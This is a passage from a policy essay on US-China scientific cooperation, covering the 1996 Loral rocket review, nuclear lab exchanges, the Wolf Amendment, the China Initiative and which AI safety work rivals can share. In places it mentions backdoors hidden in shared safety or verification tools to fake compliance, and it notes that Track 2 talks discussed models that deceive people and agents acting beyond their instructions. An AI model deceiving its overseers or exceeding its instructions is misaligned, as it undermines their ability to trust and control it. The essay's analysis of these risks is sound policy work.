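China Great Wall, the state-owned company that sold the launch, blamed a broken wire in the inertial measurement unit, which tracks the rocket's orientation. Insurers wanted outside engineers to check this explanation before they would cover more launches. At China Great Wall's request, a Loral vice-president chaired a review committee with members from Loral, its competitor Hughes and several other Western companies. The committee met in California and then in Beijing, where 22 Chinese participants attended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a 2003 chronology of the affair.

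The reviewers noticed that a broken wire could not explain all the flight data. They named two other possible locations for the fault and recommended testing all three. Chinese investigators had already ruled out one of these, but when they tested it, they found the failing connection that had caused the crash. The reviewers also recommended stricter quality control, backups for critical parts, and more attention to the safety of people near the launch site.

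Loral had no export licence for this work, and its licence for the satellite forbade any help that might improve Chinese rockets. It faxed the review to China before any American official had read it, and a Pentagon analyst found out about it from a trade newspaper.

A rocket that launches satellites is much like one that carries warheads. The CIA compared the two across 11 kinds of technology and found six the same, four similar, and only the warhead unique to missiles. American agencies disagreed about how much the review had helped China. The CIA saw no significant transfer of missile technology, while a Pentagon office expected Chinese missiles to become more reliable. A team from several agencies worried most that Chinese engineers, having watched Western engineers trace a failure to its cause, could use the same method on any missile that failed.

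A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated and unanimously approved a report, which was published in a public version in May 1999. The committee judged that China could adapt the repaired guidance system for the DF-31, a mobile nuclear missile, but would probably use a better system if it had one.

In *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University study, four specialists disputed much of the Cox Report (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). One of them, Lewis Franklin, who had spent his career analysing Soviet and Chinese missiles, thought the adaptation was possible but unlikely, because a mobile missile has to work in different conditions. He found no credible evidence that China had stolen anything during the accident reviews. But he agreed that the example of rigorous fault analysis might help China design better missiles, so he and the committee disagreed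 mainly about how much it would help.

By October 2003, China had reported 28 successful launches in a row, but its engineers might have made its rockets more reliable without American help. More reliable Chinese rockets also benefited American companies. The Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was* quotes Franklin as saying that these rockets mostly launched American-built satellites, which helped American manufacturers dominate the Asian market.

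Loral settled in 2002 for $20 million, including a $14 million fine and $6 million to improve compliance, without admitting or denying the charges. A year later, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million over 123 alleged violations, some of them from an earlier accident review. Both companies acknowledged that such help could aid missile development. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigations.

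The case supports people who worry about sharing safety knowledge, because the most useful thing China received was probably a general skill. An American who taught Chinese engineers to diagnose why an AI model had failed would be sharing a similar skill. But Loral also ignored a licensing rule meant to catch this problem, which is a stronger reason to have officials review safety advice before anyone sends it than to ban all such advice.

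### The nuclear laboratories

The Cox committee also investigated nuclear espionage. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a Chinese document with details of the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

Part of this was well founded. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also said contacts between US and Chinese laboratories could be valuable for safety and nonproliferation.

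Those contacts had become a formal programme in 1994. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how it began. Siegfried Hecker then directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, and wanted to know how well China guarded its nuclear material. After visits in both directions, his team also suspected that Chinese warheads lacked a basic safety design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside accidentally detonates at one point.

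Officials in Washington worried about spying and kept the programme narrow. Several agencies had to approve each topic, counterintelligence staff took part, and each of the three American laboratories assigned only two people. In June 1998, at an institute in Beijing, the two sides demonstrated a complete system for tracking and protecting nuclear material. By the end of the year they planned to use one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant and to work together on detecting nuclear tests with seismic instruments.

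The Cox committee finished its classified report in January 1999, and in February the Chinese agencies put the seismic work on hold. They soon cancelled other activities, while Congress and American agencies also discouraged contact. The committee had recommended that inspectors general from five agencies examine the risks of scientific exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association, but it had not asked either side to pull back.

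Nobody has shown that the programme leaked weapons secrets. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford study's chapter on the programme, found no evidence that it had helped China develop weapons, though he worked at one of the laboratories that ran it. The process began with a specific finding of espionage outside this programme, which people extended to the programme only because they suspected Chinese scientists more generally.

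The Cox Report encouraged that suspicion by portraying the Communist Party's top leaders as controlling all state, military and commercial activity, and by treating essentially all Chinese visitors as potential spies. It also claimed that the main aim of China's civilian economy was to support the army, citing the "sixteen-character policy". The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston checked the report's source and found that the policy covered only military factories that were starting to make civilian goods. State-owned enterprises in the military industry produced about 5% of China's industrial output.

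Hecker's account of what happened next is some of the best evidence that a hostile description can block cooperation. In 2004 the former head of China's weapons laboratory told him that contacts could resume if the US Energy Department stated in writing that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wanted to resume. He could get other Bush administration officials to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced them that cooperation could not have helped the United States.

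The Chinese side would not drop the demand because the Cox Report had humiliated its scientists at home. Many Chinese people, including some of the scientists' own relatives, believed the charge that the country's nuclear pioneers had relied on stolen secrets. Relations were good at the time, and American and Chinese officials both wanted to restore the contacts, but they failed to agree on a single word. Hecker championed the programme and may understate other obstacles, such as American fears of further spying.

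Cooperation on nuclear security continued through other channels. American laboratories worked with China's civilian institutes, helped protect radioactive material at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and helped China set up a training centre that opened in 2016. The Cox Report's effects therefore fit the weaker claim about hostile framing better than the strong one, although one important channel never reopened.

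The United States lost a source of information about China's weapons complex. Earlier American visitors to the Chinese test site gathered information on its geology that later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs, according to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. The cancelled seismic work might also have helped resolve disputes such as whether China secretly tested a weapon in 2020. Hecker believes better security practices spread from civilian sites to military ones, but he cannot say how far. Meanwhile, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's, mainly on science relevant to weapons and rarely on security.

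Closing the programme may also have had a security benefit. Chinese scientists wanted to move on to basic research, which they said would let them improve their science more cheaply. They were also less open than they seemed. During Hecker's visit in October 1994, his hosts' laboratory tested a design for a more advanced warhead without his knowledge. A broader programme could have helped China's weapons work, but the one that ended in 1999 offered little opportunity for that.

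Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, blames on "strategic competition" (NTI, 2026). In July 2026 NTI held unofficial talks with Chinese experts at the training centre to continue the discussion.

### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or any Chinese-owned company. The rule is named after Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who then chaired the House subcommittee that set NASA's budget. It exempts activities that officials certify as posing no risk of technology transfer, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2025).

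Wolf acted mainly on his general view of China. In SpaceNews, he wrote that China, as one of the world's worst human rights abusers, did not deserve to be rewarded with cooperation. In the Congressional Record (2011), he said that the Chinese army led the space programme and was spying on American agencies and companies, and that a planned visit to China by NASA's head had troubled him. In neither place did he identify a leak from a joint NASA project. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Security and U.S.-Sino Scientific Collaboration* quotes him as saying "we have nothing to gain from dealing with them." But Wolf was right that the army was heavily involved in the space programme, and someone with a much milder view of China could have wanted strict rules for that reason.

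China's space programme has gone well without NASA. In 2019 it made the first soft landing on the far side of the Moon, and in 2020 it brought back samples from the near side. It later brought back the first samples from the far side, which Hu and Tang (2024) celebrate in *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats*, an article in a Chinese official newspaper. China also built its own space station after it was excluded from the international one. Hung, who has published a legal study of the amendment, calls excluding China from space cooperation "fruitless".

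China was planning a space station before the Wolf Amendment, so the amendment did not prompt the project. Wolf himself said in November 2011 that China was already launching components for one. One aim of the amendment was to stop Americans from helping China's space programme, which it could do even if the programme succeeded. Nobody has measured how much technology it kept from China, or how much China would have learned from joint projects.

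The losses are easier to see, because NASA scientists cannot plan a joint mission with Chinese colleagues or casually compare results with them. Still, some contact continues. The Space Review reported that NASA and its Chinese counterpart discussed using an American lunar orbiter to observe the 2019 landing site, and Verdict reported that NASA-funded researchers received permission to apply for the near-side samples.

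In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute thinks the amendment is still necessary because the Chinese army's involvement in the space programme extends to prominent universities. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council answers that arms-export rules already protect sensitive technology, and that the amendment prevents small projects that could build trust. Loral broke those rules in 1996, which weakens Hart's argument.

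Congress renewed the restriction in January 2026. According to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*, researchers may not use NASA money for a paper whose authors all come from American and Chinese institutions. If a Canadian co-author joins them, the paper generally counts as multilateral and is allowed. The distinction is odd because the Chinese co-authors learn just as much either way. The same rule would apply to an AI paper funded by NASA.

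### Disease-control staff in Beijing

By December 2019 the CDC, the American agency behind the folic acid and influenza projects, employed 14 people in China, down from 47. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* gives the figure of 47 for January 2017, when Trump took office, while Greenberg's *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (2020) gives it for March 2019. Most of those who left were Chinese employees, but the number of Americans also fell from eight to three, and the programme for detecting new diseases lost all four of its Americans.

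Linda Quick, an epidemiologist, held one of the American posts inside China's disease-control agency, where she trained the people it sent to investigate outbreaks. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. The first cases of COVID-19 may have appeared as early as November 2019.

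The decline was partly financial. Congress had given the CDC about $600 million for global disease detection after the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and that money ran out in 2019. The agency then concentrated on ten countries, not including China. The CDC also said that China's programme had matured and no longer needed an American adviser. American health officials had argued for years over whether China should pay for its own training.

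A general view of China as a rival probably played a part too. An American official told Reuters that the White House thought these ties benefited China but not the United States, and had pressed agencies to cut their programmes there. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, described the administration's message as "Don't work with China, they're our rival". Both were critics, and the official was anonymous, but their claims are consistent with the closure of two other American agencies' offices in Beijing. One of those agencies said that China's development model did not match American values and that the agency's access to Chinese officials had fallen sharply.

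It's unclear whether more staff would have changed the course of the pandemic. The CDC learned of 27 unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but Chinese officials did not acknowledge that the virus spread between people until 20 January. An American with friends among the Chinese investigators might have heard about the spread during those three weeks, and perhaps about the first cases a little before the CDC did. Bao-Ping Zhu, who once held Quick's post, thought governments could have moved much faster with that information.

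Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, thought an embedded adviser would probably have made little difference, because Chinese authorities were suppressing information. The CDC's director was already talking to the head of China's agency in early January. The United States offered to send a team on 6 January, but no American experts got in until a World Health Organization visit in mid-February. An adviser might have met the same secrecy, and even an early warning would have helped only if American leaders had acted on it. The cut removed a fairly inexpensive chance of getting better information, but nobody can say how large that chance was.

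### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Such espionage was a real problem. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies. Xu received a 20-year sentence.

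But prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants, often without accusing them of stealing anything. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative, with about 150 defendants, and found that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because many of the accused, including alleged hackers, were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

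Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial. Prosecutors said he had hidden his ties to a Beijing university to receive NASA funding that the Wolf Amendment would have barred. The jury could not reach a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. They did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese heritage, for lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme and for tax offences.

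The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had not found that bias drove its cases. But he said grouping them under China's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. He kept prosecuting Chinese espionage as part of a wider strategy against hostile governments. His decision suggests prosecutors could pursue specific crimes without presenting the cases as a campaign about one country.

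Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group. Using publication records, the team also found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain some of that rise.

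A comparison group helps to separate these causes. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, examined a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health's investigations of scientists' foreign ties from 2018. It followed over 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with other foreigners. The first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the study took account of each paper's influence. The pandemic may still have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

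*Building a Wall around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn and colleagues, avoids much of that difficulty because its student data end in 2019. It finds that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and that many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The paper also estimates that rising anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

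These studies are better evidence of harm than the anecdotes about individual researchers, but they can't fully separate the effects of hostile rhetoric from those of hostile acts. A scientist who stops writing to a colleague in Shanghai may dislike how politicians talk about China, or may fear arrest. The studies also measure only the harm, not how many thefts the investigations deterred, so they can't show whether the effort was worthwhile overall.

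### Restrictions since 2025

In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health cut off institutions in China from its restricted databases of sensitive genetic and health records, a limited measure against a particular risk. A month later Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. In August Trump undercut the announcement by saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The threat may still have discouraged applicants who could not tell which statement to believe.

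NASA also tightened its rules, confirming in September 2025 that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its buildings and networks. The Wolf Amendment had not required this, since it concerns institutions. Northwestern University still tells its researchers that a Chinese citizen may work on a NASA grant but an American with a post at a Chinese university may not. A rule about nationality also covers Chinese students who have never worked for a Chinese institution, whereas a rule about employers targets people who might have obligations to one.

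In February 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley, asked NASA and the FBI for records since 2015 on compliance with the amendment. They cited earlier findings that some researchers funded by the Energy Department had kept ties to Chinese institutions. If their inquiry finds that technology leaked through NASA grants, it would provide the kind of specific evidence that Wolf lacked in 2011.

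## Which AI safety work rivals can share

Under a middle position in the dispute over AI, whether to cooperate would depend on the kind of work involved, whereas the Wolf Amendment restricts cooperation based on who the partner is. On this view, the United States and China could safely agree on how companies should report AI accidents, but should be much more careful about jointly testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus.

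Bucknall and colleagues worked out this position in most detail. They ask what could go wrong, technically, when rivals work together on AI safety, and they identify four risks:

1. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It could help the rival more than the country that leads.
3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate whether a model could attack a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points.
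4. It could give the rival an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They then rate four kinds of work against these risks. Verification means checking a claim, such as how many chips a data centre holds. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

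| Kind of work | Makes all AI more capable | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

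Verification suits cooperation between rivals because an inspector can check a claim without learning much else. For example, a yes or no answer can tell an inspector whether a company trained its model on a particular dataset without revealing what else it used. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory, also limits what inspectors can learn. The planes carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed can inspect the plane first or supply one of its own.

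Protocols are even better suited to cooperation because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The main danger is that governments and companies use standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese organisations have sometimes done this but usually do not.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and none of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution as an affiliation. A Chinese official might well rate verification as riskier, since it could involve American inspectors entering a data centre. The paper also leaves out benefits. A shared definition of an AI incident is low-risk partly because it does little by itself, and the researchers warn against treating the ranking as a reason to avoid evaluations or infrastructure.

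### A joint test for help with biological weapons

To test whether a model could help a terrorist make a dangerous virus, American and Chinese scientists might give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then ask experts to grade each group's plans.

The marking scheme alone would show which steps the experts consider difficult and which answers they think are right. The testers would also have to draw out the model's best performance, and the methods for doing so can improve its other work. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance so much that some developers have built it into their models' standing instructions. Finally, a government that wanted a model to help design weapons could use the test to measure its progress. American officials already suspect the Chinese army of biological research with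 military uses, so they would take that possibility seriously.

For a test like this, "moderate" looks too low. But much of the test isn't sensitive. The two teams could agree on how many volunteers to use, what to compare them with, and how large an improvement should cause alarm, without exchanging any questions. Each could then put its own secret questions to the same open-weight model and report only whether the model had reached that threshold. If their results differed, they would know that one test was missing something or raising false alarms. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure computing environments that keep the test questions private.

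Divided this way, most of the joint test is a protocol, so the four categories are a rough guide. It is more useful to ask what information rivals would have to exchange for each task.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes that the two countries begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, also co-wrote the earlier paper, which had put evaluations among the harder areas. He suggests that the countries compare how they organise "red teams", people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. Neither side would share specialist knowledge in fields like biology or explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. He wants American AI companies to help spot accidental leaks, though he warns that they have interests of their own. He also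 rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

Singer thinks China now has something to contribute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. If so, each side could use the other's tests to check its own.

His limits may still be too loose. The Western engineers who reviewed the 1996 rocket crash probably helped China most by demonstrating a method of finding faults, and red teams would also compare such methods. But red teams already publish a lot about how they work, so officials would have to judge how much a private conversation added.

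### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code, such as a thief or a rogue officer, from detonating a nuclear weapon. The United States had a selfish reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons too, because a stolen Soviet bomb could have destroyed an American city. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

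China asked for the same help and didn't get it. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington. According to Hecker, Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The officials' reading of the treaty was disputable, because its ban on helping others make nuclear weapons applies to countries that don't have them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

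The Clinton administration also withheld the technology from China in the early 1990s because it feared that sharing it would teach China too much about American weapons, according to a New York Times report quoted by the arms control specialist Lewis (2007) in *No PALs For Paks*.

The United States helped the Soviet Union, its main enemy, at one of the most dangerous times in the Cold War, and two decades later refused to help China, which it was courting as a counterweight to the Soviets. If hostility determined whether countries cooperate, we would expect the reverse. The Soviet case is good evidence against the strong claim that hostile framing blocks all cooperation, at least where the leading country can give something away without needing a promise in return. The Chinese case shows that law and secrecy can stop cooperation even when relations are fairly good.

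RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, instead argues that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate. It says the lack of such contact with China and Pakistan hindered sharing, even though other circumstances tended to favour it.

The other two accounts confirm that Washington refused China, but neither gives lack of contact as the reason. Contact was limited in 1982, when Agnew became the first Westerner to see the test site, but it had grown by the early 1990s. Hecker describes Chinese weapons scientists visiting Los Alamos in 1988 and an American group touring the test site in 1990, yet Washington still refused. Contact wasn't enough in the Chinese case, though it may have helped in the Soviet one.

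American and Chinese experts should start meeting now, as RAND advises, even if they only repeat what they already agree on, so that they know each other when one side has something urgent to share. This advice doesn't need much evidence, because they would lose little by following it.

The United States also refused Pakistan. According to the report that Lewis quotes, Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. Chinese and American companies could have the same suspicion about each other's safety software. They could avoid the problem by publishing the method and letting each side build its own version.

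### When safety work makes AI more useful

American officials also worried that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it might keep them closer to readiness, which could raise the overall risk. RAND applies this worry to AI, comparing it to the way drivers may go faster once they have seatbelts and brakes. If a new technique halved the rate at which a military AI system made dangerous errors, but the Chinese army then used the system in ten times as many places, there would be five times as many errors.

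Safety techniques can also improve a model directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate more highly. Developers can use this to stop a chatbot from helping someone poison people, but it also makes the chatbot better at everything else its raters like. It would work just as well for teaching Communist Party ideology. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips. A developer could also use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

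RAND argues that even if secrecy only delays China's researchers, a lead of a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. It accepts that there is truth in the objection that these researchers are highly skilled and will discover most of this anyway. Chris McGuire estimates the American lead at eight months, so a technique that saved Chinese developers two months would cut it by a quarter.

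The objection is weaker for techniques that are already public. Developers in both countries have used human feedback for years, so American experts would protect nothing by refusing to discuss the basic method. A safety technique's usefulness is also an advantage, because companies will voluntarily adopt one that improves their product but have every reason to skip one that only delays a launch. The objection is strongest for unpublished methods that would improve the most capable models.

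That concern hardly applies to a form for reporting accidents. RAND therefore thinks it is safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss how to manage risks, where to draw red lines for dangerous abilities, and how to run a safety institute, though it concedes that some of this could have the seatbelt effect too. The United States might learn more than it taught. As of January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers had discussed it without settling on the best way to do it.

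### Topics in both countries' documents

Some work might be safe to share but interest only one of the two countries. The document comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues helps identify work that interests both, because it covers ways of governing AI as well as risks.

The researchers adapted a list of categories from Georgetown University and used it to tag 430 passages, 241 from Chinese documents and 189 from American ones. Two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and discussed the topics they had judged differently. They called an overlap strong if most of the passages showed the same understanding, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if the countries mostly understood or emphasised the topic differently. They didn't measure how consistently they had tagged the passages, so another team might have rated some topics a level higher or lower.

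| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users not knowing how a system works | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Testing models; attacking them to find flaws; outside audits; registration; labelling AI-made content |
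| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosing information; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

Risk management and incident reporting look like some of the safest subjects to discuss, but the documents overlap only weakly on risk assessments and on disclosing information. This complicates the advice to begin with protocols, because negotiators might take longest to agree on the low-risk subjects. Testing models carries more risk, but the two countries start closer together on it. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable.

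American and Chinese safety tests can overlap moderately and still differ in purpose. In American documents, the question was how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. One 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted them. CAICT, the academy under China's industry ministry, did test models on hazardous chemicals, but it grouped the chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A model could pass such a test by refusing to discuss poisons by name, and still help someone who described the chemistry without naming the product. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests for extreme risks suggest that some Chinese researchers have since moved closer to the American approach.

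Siddiqui and colleagues would assign different subjects to different groups. Officials would discuss tests for dangerous abilities and how to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would deal only with the safety of commercial products. Companies would work on labelling AI-made content, and participants in unofficial dialogues would discuss newer ideas, such as using the amount of computing power to decide which models need registration. Because these talks would be separate, a dispute among officials need not stop engineers from agreeing on how to label content.

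### What verification can check

Verification research may be safe to share, but verification has to work before it can take the place of trust.

One approach is to prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification. According to a 2025 article on AI in nuclear command systems on the website The Republic of Agora, proof that a system will never falter under standard operating conditions is "becoming a reality for certain classes of AI problems". Those classes do not yet seem to include language models or agents that deal with people, since Bucknall and colleagues called the methods severely underdeveloped for such systems in April 2025. A proof also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. It cannot show a foreign government which software a command centre is running, so it could not by itself confirm that either country was keeping AI out of decisions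 about nuclear weapons.

Another approach is the verifiable audit. A company could use cryptography to prove that a particular model had earned a particular test score, without revealing the model. An American regulator could then believe a Chinese company's reported score without trusting the company. But the proof would not show that the test was any good, or that the company would release the same model it had tested.

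Governments could also track computing power, for example with chips that record how their owners use them. These chips would have to keep working even if their owners tampered with them. Bucknall and colleagues described the technology as nascent in 2025 and suggested spot checks of shipments as a backup. People can fool spot checks too, and smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers.

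Anyone who helps build a checking tool could hide a backdoor in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the best protection is to develop the tool in public and pay large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This is one of the few arrangements that might satisfy an official who expects the worst of the other side, because the official's own engineers could read all the code.

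In May 2026, McGuire judged that nobody could verify an agreement on AI safety. That still seems right for a limit on developing the strongest models, because none of these methods would reliably find a hidden data centre or reveal what an army had installed.

Narrower promises are easier to check. If Chinese companies agreed to publish safety results with every open-weight model, anyone could check whether the results had appeared, as SemiAnalysis did. Anyone with enough computing power could also repeat the tests. A company could avoid such a promise by keeping its most dangerous model private, but that would at least stop the model from spreading.

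## What the US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026 show

If describing China as hostile prevents cooperation, the record should show the two governments agreeing on AI mainly when Americans described China less harshly, and never when the rhetoric was harshest. If cooperation depends on the two governments' interests instead, agreements should have followed frightening events and trade bargains, regardless of the rhetoric. If hostile framing only makes cooperation harder, agreements should have come late and contained little.

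The official record is only a rough test of these predictions because it contains just a handful of agreements. American officials also often spoke harshly of China and tightened chip controls in the same month, so a Chinese refusal could be a response to either. Agreements reached amid hostile talk are more informative than refusals.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened its limits on chip sales to China. Two weeks later, at Bletchley Park in England, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had asked the British government to withdraw China's invitation. The declaration contained no specific commitments. On the summit's second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which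 did not include China, agreed on testing models before release.

Biden and Xi met in California that month and agreed to hold government talks on AI. A few hours later a reporter asked Biden whether he still considered Xi a dictator, and Biden said he did. China's foreign ministry condemned the remark, but Chinese officials still attended the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The Geneva meeting went badly. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an essay by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, the Americans focused on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese focused on American restrictions against their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. McGuire sees the Chinese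 complaints about restrictions as a bid for concessions, but Chinese officials had a new reason to complain because Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips on the day of the meeting.

If the American delegates had been more polite, the Geneva meeting might have been more pleasant, but they would still have refused to lift the chip controls. Sending people who understood the models would probably have helped more. There was no second meeting, and later that year the United States brought together the AI safety institutes of several countries in San Francisco without inviting China.

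The United States and China still agreed on some AI issues despite the failure in Geneva. They co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations that year. In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government had to give up anything it was known to want, and neither offered a way to verify that it was keeping the commitment. Still, they agreed on one of the most dangerous uses of AI two weeks before the United States imposed another round of chip controls.

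### The gap and the unofficial talks

Official talks on AI then stopped until 2026. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Some people had expected the White House to revive the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, but it showed little interest and negotiated mainly about chips.

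This period best fits the argument that treating China as hostile blocks cooperation, because talk of an AI race was common and the two governments agreed on nothing. But the new US administration also had little enthusiasm for working on AI safety with any country. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it refused to sign a declaration on AI that China and about 60 other signatories accepted. Officials who see little danger in AI have little reason to discuss its risks with China, whatever they think of China.

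Experts kept meeting in the meantime, both in Track 2 dialogues, which include only non-officials, and in Track 1.5 dialogues, which officials also attend in a private capacity. According to the Geopolitechs essay, the participants often meant different things by "AI safety". The Chinese usually wanted to discuss chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and the registration of models, while the Americans wanted to discuss models that deceive people and agents that act beyond their instructions. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States was leading the conversation about safety when it had no national AI law. The Americans pointed to a California law on advanced models and to existing consumer protection rules.

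These meetings produced ideas that officials could use. The Americans suggested working together on test methods, biosecurity assessments and limits on what AI agents may do, without sharing the models. One proposal was to build a kill switch into the most advanced systems. The author believes such discussions become meaningless if people start by assuming the other side is evil, which is close to the argument that treating China as uniformly hostile blocks cooperation.

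But the same essay lists four Chinese objections to official cooperation, and better framing would address only part of one:

1. Chinese analysts find it hard to trust safety proposals from a country that treats the contest as zero-sum and keeps tightening its controls on chips.
2. Joint tests could let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Inspecting a model's inner workings would probably cross a red line, while a promise without inspection would be hard to verify.
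3. A deal between the two largest AI powers could weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations.
4. Congress or a later president could abandon any agreement.

An American president could stop calling AI a race tomorrow, and the last three objections would remain.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. It could find unknown software flaws and, by some accounts, quickly turn them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners because most of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Chow reports that the model increased high-level concern about AI in both the US and China. On 24 April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Xi in Beijing.

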